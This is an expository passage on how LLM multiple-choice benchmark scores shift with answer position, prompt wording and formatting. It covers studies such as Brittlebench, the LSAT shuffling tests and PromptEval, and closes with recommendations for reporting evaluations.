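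The three subjects also cause a problem in an experiment on few-shot examples, where the correct answers to all five solved examples had the same letter. The paper compares scores on the three subjects, which are hard, with a baseline from the whole of MMLU, so accuracy appears to drop by 12 to 28 points. Microsoft's phi-2, for instance, scored between 36.7% and 41.7% with the one-letter examples. Its listed baseline was 56.8%, but it scored only 41.0% on the same three subjects with ordinary examples. When both scores come from the three subjects, the largest loss for any model is 11 points, for Llama-2-7B with the examples' answers at A, and no other loss exceeds 7.

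The comparison of scoring methods used all of MMLU. Relative to symbol scoring, which compares the probabilities of the letters, τ was 0.709 for hybrid scoring and 0.527 for cloze scoring. Cloze scoring brought RStd below 4 for every model, as expected when the prompt doesn't list the options. The remaining RStd can't be a response to option order, and probably reflects differences in difficulty between the items whose answers happen to be at A, B, C or D. Hybrid scoring lowered RStd for nine of the 11 models, and Alzahrani and colleagues recommend it as a compromise. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 17 points, which is a large loss if the aim is to find out what a model knows.

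Removing the subject's name from the instruction, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and τ stayed above 0.9. Sclar and colleagues found far larger effects, but they searched hundreds of formats for the best and worst.

### Counting answers that survive a shuffle

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the option texts throughout MMLU while keeping the labels in order. They tested ten open models with five solved examples per prompt, and all ten scored lower on the paper's new measure. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%.

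The measure counts an item only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, and averages the result over two shuffles. It can't exceed the original score, and it falls below that score if shuffling turns any right answer wrong, even if the model gains as many right answers on other items. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't show that ordinary accuracy went down, despite the paper's title.

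A simple calculation suggests how much of the fall comes from guessing. Imagine a model with no selection bias at all, which knows some answers and picks at random among four options for the rest. Three quarters of its guesses are wrong and one quarter are right, so it has one lucky answer for every three errors. After a shuffle it guesses again and loses three quarters of its lucky answers. Its score on the measure of Gupta and colleagues is then lower than its original score by a quarter of its error rate:

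expected fall = (100% − original score) / 4

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this calculation predicts a fall of 4.9 points, and the actual fall was 5.0. For Gemma, it predicts 12.1, and the actual fall was 13.7. Across the ten models, guessing of this kind would account for roughly three quarters or more of the fall. The measure would therefore look much the same if the models had no bias. The calculation doesn't rule out bias, because real models don't guess evenly.

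Gupta and colleagues present the measure partly as a way to remove credit for lucky answers, and it suits that purpose better. Under it, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on MMLU's moral scenarios fell from 31.4% to 7.1%. Random guessing would produce the correct answer in both orders 6.25% of the time, so the model probably knew very few of the answers.

Some of the remaining loss may occur because most MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, and shuffling disrupts that order. The losses were largest in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics.

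### Why an ordinary score changes less

On an ordinary benchmark the correct answers are spread over the positions, so a model that picks A too often gains on the questions whose answer is A and loses on the others. In MMLU, each letter is the correct answer to between 22.9% and 26.9% of the questions. The 27-point difference between putting all the answers at A and putting them all at D therefore has very little effect on the published score. When all the answers are moved to one letter, llama-30B's four scores average 53.4%, almost the same as its ordinary 53.1%. For GPT-3.5 both figures are 67.2%.

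Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ran a set of models four times on 899 questions from Chilean teacher examinations, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Some of the models tended to avoid D, but the ordinary scores were still very close to the averages of the four runs because the correct answers in the benchmark are roughly balanced across the positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports similar agreement, within 2.2 points, for three models that answered legal questions after seeing only the options. Rotating the options doesn't prevent models from answering without the question, since a correct answer that stands out by its wording does so in any position.

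Spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters cancels the bias only in the total score. The model still gets individual items wrong because of where the answer is, and a subject with few items or an uneven mix of letters can have a distorted score. In MMLU's high school statistics subject, 102 of the 216 correct answers are at D, which would lower llama-30B's score and raise Falcon-40B-Instruct's.

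### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the one-position test on eight newer models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion. For each model they report the gap between its best and worst position. The models answered directly or, in the chain-of-thought columns, after a prompt to think step by step. None used a built-in thinking mode. The gaps in points were:

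| Model | English, zero-shot | English, five-shot | English, chain-of-thought | Chinese, chain-of-thought | Arabic, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
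| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The smallest model had the largest gap, 56.9 points, and the solved examples accounted for much of it. Without them, its gap was 15.3 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale greatly reduces the bias. In English, the smallest model is clearly the most biased, but size and bias are only weakly related among the other seven. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times that of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. With five examples that included written-out reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap reached 8.1 points, while three of the Qwen models stayed below 1.5. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B had the same average gap, 9.2 points, across Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

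Sampling error can't explain the largest gaps outside English. Each position had 1,425 questions, so a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Even without any bias, the highest and lowest of four scores with independent errors of that size would differ by about 2 points. Sampling error could therefore explain DeepSeek-V4's 2.2-point gap in Chinese, but not GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points. Li and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.2 did so badly in Chinese.

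Reasoning before answering has a more consistent effect than model size. In English without solved examples, chain-of-thought narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged, and slightly widened DeepSeek-V3.2's, which was already small. Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which are trained to produce long reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune, but their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier in thinking mode, while DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve because its gap with ordinary chain-of-thought was only 1.5 points.

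In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the American law school admission test and found that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on performance. Shuffling is a weaker test than moving every answer to one position, because it keeps the positions roughly balanced, so a bias toward one position can cancel out. Five of the eight models also scored above 97% on the larger of his two question sets, so they had few uncertain answers that a new order could change.

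## Studies that repeat benchmarks under many prompts

To measure how much a score varies over the range of prompts a model might receive, researchers run the same benchmarks many times with different kinds of changes to the prompts. They can trace an effect to its cause by changing only the punctuation or only the order of the options, but such an experiment doesn't measure this wider variation. *Brittlebench*, a project led by researchers at Meta, ran repeated tests on both commercial and open models. The figures below come from its October 2026 version.

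### Fifteen perturbations

The researchers used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA, and also tested two open models on a programming benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. They applied 15 perturbations in four groups. The table gives the largest loss in each group, in points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompts included no solved examples.

| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
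|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, missing function words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added text | a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
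| Average | | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 loses an average of 2.6 points and GPT-5 loses 5.1 when only the worst perturbation from each group is counted. Averaged over all 15 perturbations, they lose 1.5 and 4.1 points.

Many of the changes also go beyond formatting. The typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, which a reader would notice. The questions generally remained answerable. In a check of 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes, an LLM judge found only five that had lost crucial information. But sensitivity to misspelled words is a different weakness from sensitivity to formatting details such as a colon. Padding is closer to pure formatting, and its effect on Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.5.

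GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Even on the original prompts it scored only 74.0%, below the 75.7% scored by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Its losses are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs when people use it for hard questions.

Grading may account for some of the largest drops. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below random guessing. The grader accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag, and the model probably often failed to produce the tag. Hua and colleagues blame this kind of failure for much of the reported sensitivity. On the programming benchmark, the models copied errors from the prompt into their code. When the prompt contained split words, a model might write "numbe r" as a variable name, and the program would not run. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score on this benchmark from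 37.2% to 0.9%.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models on a given benchmark in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even between neighbours with almost equal scores, so the rank correlations are more informative. If two neighbours among six models trade places, Spearman's correlation falls from 1 to 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was below 0.94 for every perturbation, ranging from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for added line breaks. The typical change was therefore larger than one swap, but smaller than the biggest rank shifts that Alzahrani and colleagues produced by moving the correct answers.

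### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of all these scores, over every item and every prompt, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' averages + average variance within an item

The variance of the items' averages reflects difficulty, since some items are right under nearly every prompt and others under almost none. The variance within an item reflects answers that change between right and wrong when the prompt changes. Take four items under two prompts:

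| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Five of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The average variance within an item is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The prompt therefore accounts for 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, of the total variance.

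In *Brittlebench*, the prompt's share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A large share can leave the average score unchanged. If the model had answered item 2 wrong under the first prompt and right under the second, the score would be 50% under both prompts, but the prompt's share would rise to half.

The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 93.2% on 1,037 law school admission test questions both before and after Ku shuffled the answer choices. Between the two runs, 32 right answers became wrong and 32 wrong answers became right. The formula gives a prompt share of 24% for these runs.

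Some of this variation may be random rather than caused by the prompt. When Ku asked QwQ-32B each question five times without changing anything, its answers varied on 11% of the questions. *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so the share it attributes to prompts includes this random variation, and the researchers therefore call it an upper bound. The share also depends on which perturbations they chose, since harsher ones would raise it.

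They attribute the prompt's high share of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, more than half, to saturation, meaning that most models now know about the same amount and differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, since guesses that change with the prompt also raise the prompt's share on hard benchmarks.

Repeated runs can separate random variation from the effect of the prompt. *MAWILE* (2026) did this for LLM judges. On one dataset, Gemma-3-4B changed 0.3% to 0.4% of its verdicts when it judged the same items again, and 13.8% to 16.0% after changes that preserved the meaning. For that judge, random variation explains almost none of the instability.

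### Reasoning models on a law school test

Ku also varied the instructions, and found almost no effect on the strongest models. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong choices. The third demanded a single letter and nothing else. Accuracy in percent on the 1,037 questions was:

| Model | Simple | Expert persona and method | Letter only |
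|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

None of the differences between prompts was statistically significant for any model. A significance test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which count two scores as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference of 2 points or more. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their comparisons. The two small distilled models passed none, so their scores may change by 2 points or more with the prompt.

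At least three factors could explain the contrast with *Brittlebench*: the kind of perturbation, the models' reasoning, and how close the models were to a perfect score.

Ku's prompts changed the instructions and left the question alone, whereas the most harmful *Brittlebench* changes damaged the question itself. This difference fits the Claude results well. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to the worst word-level change but never more than 1.9 to padding, added text or paraphrases. The difference doesn't fit the GPT-5 results. GPT-5 lost 4.0 points in *Brittlebench* when the prompt included a persona, but its score moved by only 0.2 points with Ku's prompt, which also had one.

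Reasoning could explain that gap, since GPT-5 reasoned at length only in Ku's experiment, but the direct evidence is modest. In *Brittlebench*, having Claude Opus 4.5 write out a chain of thought reduced its average loss under three word-level perturbations only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. When Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, their accuracy fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. Thinking therefore helps them answer, but this result doesn't show whether it protects them from changes in the prompt. A better test would give GPT-5 the same perturbed questions at several levels of reasoning effort.

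Near-perfect scores could also explain why the strongest models were stable, as they could when Ku shuffled the choices. GPT-5 made so few errors that the number could more than double without changing its score by more than 2 points. But QwQ-32B got about 70 questions wrong and its score still hardly moved, so near-perfect scores can't be the whole explanation.

The kind of perturbation is the best-supported explanation for Claude's results. For GPT-5, the studies differ in too many ways to tell whether reasoning or a ceiling effect explains the results. Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and results for their predecessors may not apply to them.

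### What to report instead of one score

If scores vary with the prompt, an evaluator can run several prompts and summarize the results. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue that the right summary depends on what the evaluation is for. They collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions for tasks from three benchmarks and tested 16 open models on them. They also ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

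The average over all the paraphrases suits a developer who is presenting a new general-purpose model, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. The score with the best prompt suits a company that will build the model into a product with one fixed prompt, since it can search for a prompt that works. For a platform with many uses, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

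On a task of finding rhymes, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest best-prompt score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across prompts. Combining the best and average scores gives about 0.32 for Falcon-7B and 0.30 for Vicuna-13B. Either model might suit a company that has found the right prompt, but both would work poorly for most other users.

The highest of 200 scores is partly due to luck, especially with only 100 test questions per prompt, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to retest the highest-scoring prompt on new questions. They graded many of the tasks by exact match, so their low averages may understate what the models could do.

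Cost is the main obstacle to using many prompts. Running 100 templates on all of MMLU takes 1.4 million answers per model. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this with a method called PromptEval, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Its simplest version gives each prompt i a helpfulness θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

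P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

With a helpfulness of 1, a prompt has a 73% chance of a right answer on an item of difficulty 0, and 27% on an item of difficulty 2. PromptEval works in four steps:

1. It runs each prompt on a small selection of items, chosen so that all prompts and all items get about equal use.
2. It finds the values of θ and β that best fit the observed answers.
3. It uses them to predict the answers it didn't collect.
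4. It averages the observed and predicted answers for each prompt, which yields an estimated score for every prompt and so the whole distribution.

More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt, such as whether it contains a dash, so that results for one prompt can help estimate results for similar prompts.

PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 or more prompts, using as many model answers as two to four ordinary runs. Estimating the median takes the fewest answers, and the extremes take more. An evaluator can report the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what a skilled prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. The formula assumes that a helpful prompt helps on every item, which would not hold for a prompt that helps with algebra and hurts in history.

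Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. The spreads were much smaller over the whole benchmark, presumably because a template that lowers the score in one subject raises it in another. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first overall under every template. Comparing models by their total score over the 57 subjects is therefore much safer than comparing them by their score in one. Researchers who can't afford new runs can use DOVE, a large public dataset of model predictions from 2025 that varies both the layout and the instructions.

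### Choosing a favourable prompt

A developer who tries several prompts and publishes the best result gains an advantage over competitors who don't. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured this advantage for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that programs can search and compare them. Many of these models take a short instruction, and the main leaderboard lets contributors supply their own.

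One study tested six models on 11 tasks with about 40 instructions each. When bge-large used its best instruction for each task and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model used its best instructions and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, even bge-small, which normally came last. Leaderboards don't choose prompts this way, but someone who controls all the prompts could do so in a selective write-up.

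For most of the models, the published scores tended to be higher than the median score that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen obtained. A developer can cause this without bad intent by keeping the prompt that worked best during development. The bge models are partly an exception, because their default instructions were unusually poor on several tasks. Some of bge-large's rise therefore corrects an unfairly low score. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and the scores of larger models may vary less.

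### How many formats are enough

An invented example, which ignores sampling error for simplicity, shows the effect of averaging over formats. Model A averages 84% over all reasonable formats and model B averages 82%. Each model's scores across formats are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two models' scores vary independently.

Under one random format, A's expected lead over B is 2 points, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, so B scores higher 24% of the time. Averaging over ten formats divides the standard deviation by √10, to 0.9 points, and B then scores higher only about 1% of the time.

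If the models share some of the format's effect, part of it cancels when they run on the same formats. With a correlation r between their format effects, the standard deviation of the lead under one format is √(8(1 − r)), and B's chances of winning are:

| Correlation r | One format | Average of ten formats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | practically zero |

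If the effects of format on two models have a correlation of 0.9, comparing the models on one shared format is as good as using ten formats with independent effects. Real models seem to have lower correlations, nearer the top of the table. Sclar and colleagues found that when they compared two formats, the same one was better for both sizes of LLaMA-2 only 57% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 if the effects follow a bell curve. Polo and colleagues found no templates that consistently suited all their models.

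For the format effects to cancel, both models must also run on the same formats. If each developer picks a format separately, B's chance of winning returns to 24%, however strongly the effects are correlated.

### Published guidance

Readers can check for such problems only if evaluators disclose their prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini omitted the instruction templates behind their scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends publishing at least the exact template, the decoding settings (such as the sampling temperature), how the items were ordered, the number of prompt variants, and how the results were combined. It also distinguishes running the same template again, which tests whether a result is repeatable, from changing the wording or answer order, which tests whether the result depends on the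 prompt.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge". In a separate report, NIST analysed 22 frontier models using statistical models that estimate item difficulty and divide the variance among its sources. It found that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

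NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results, so it gives no guidance on how large a difference between two models must be to be meaningful.
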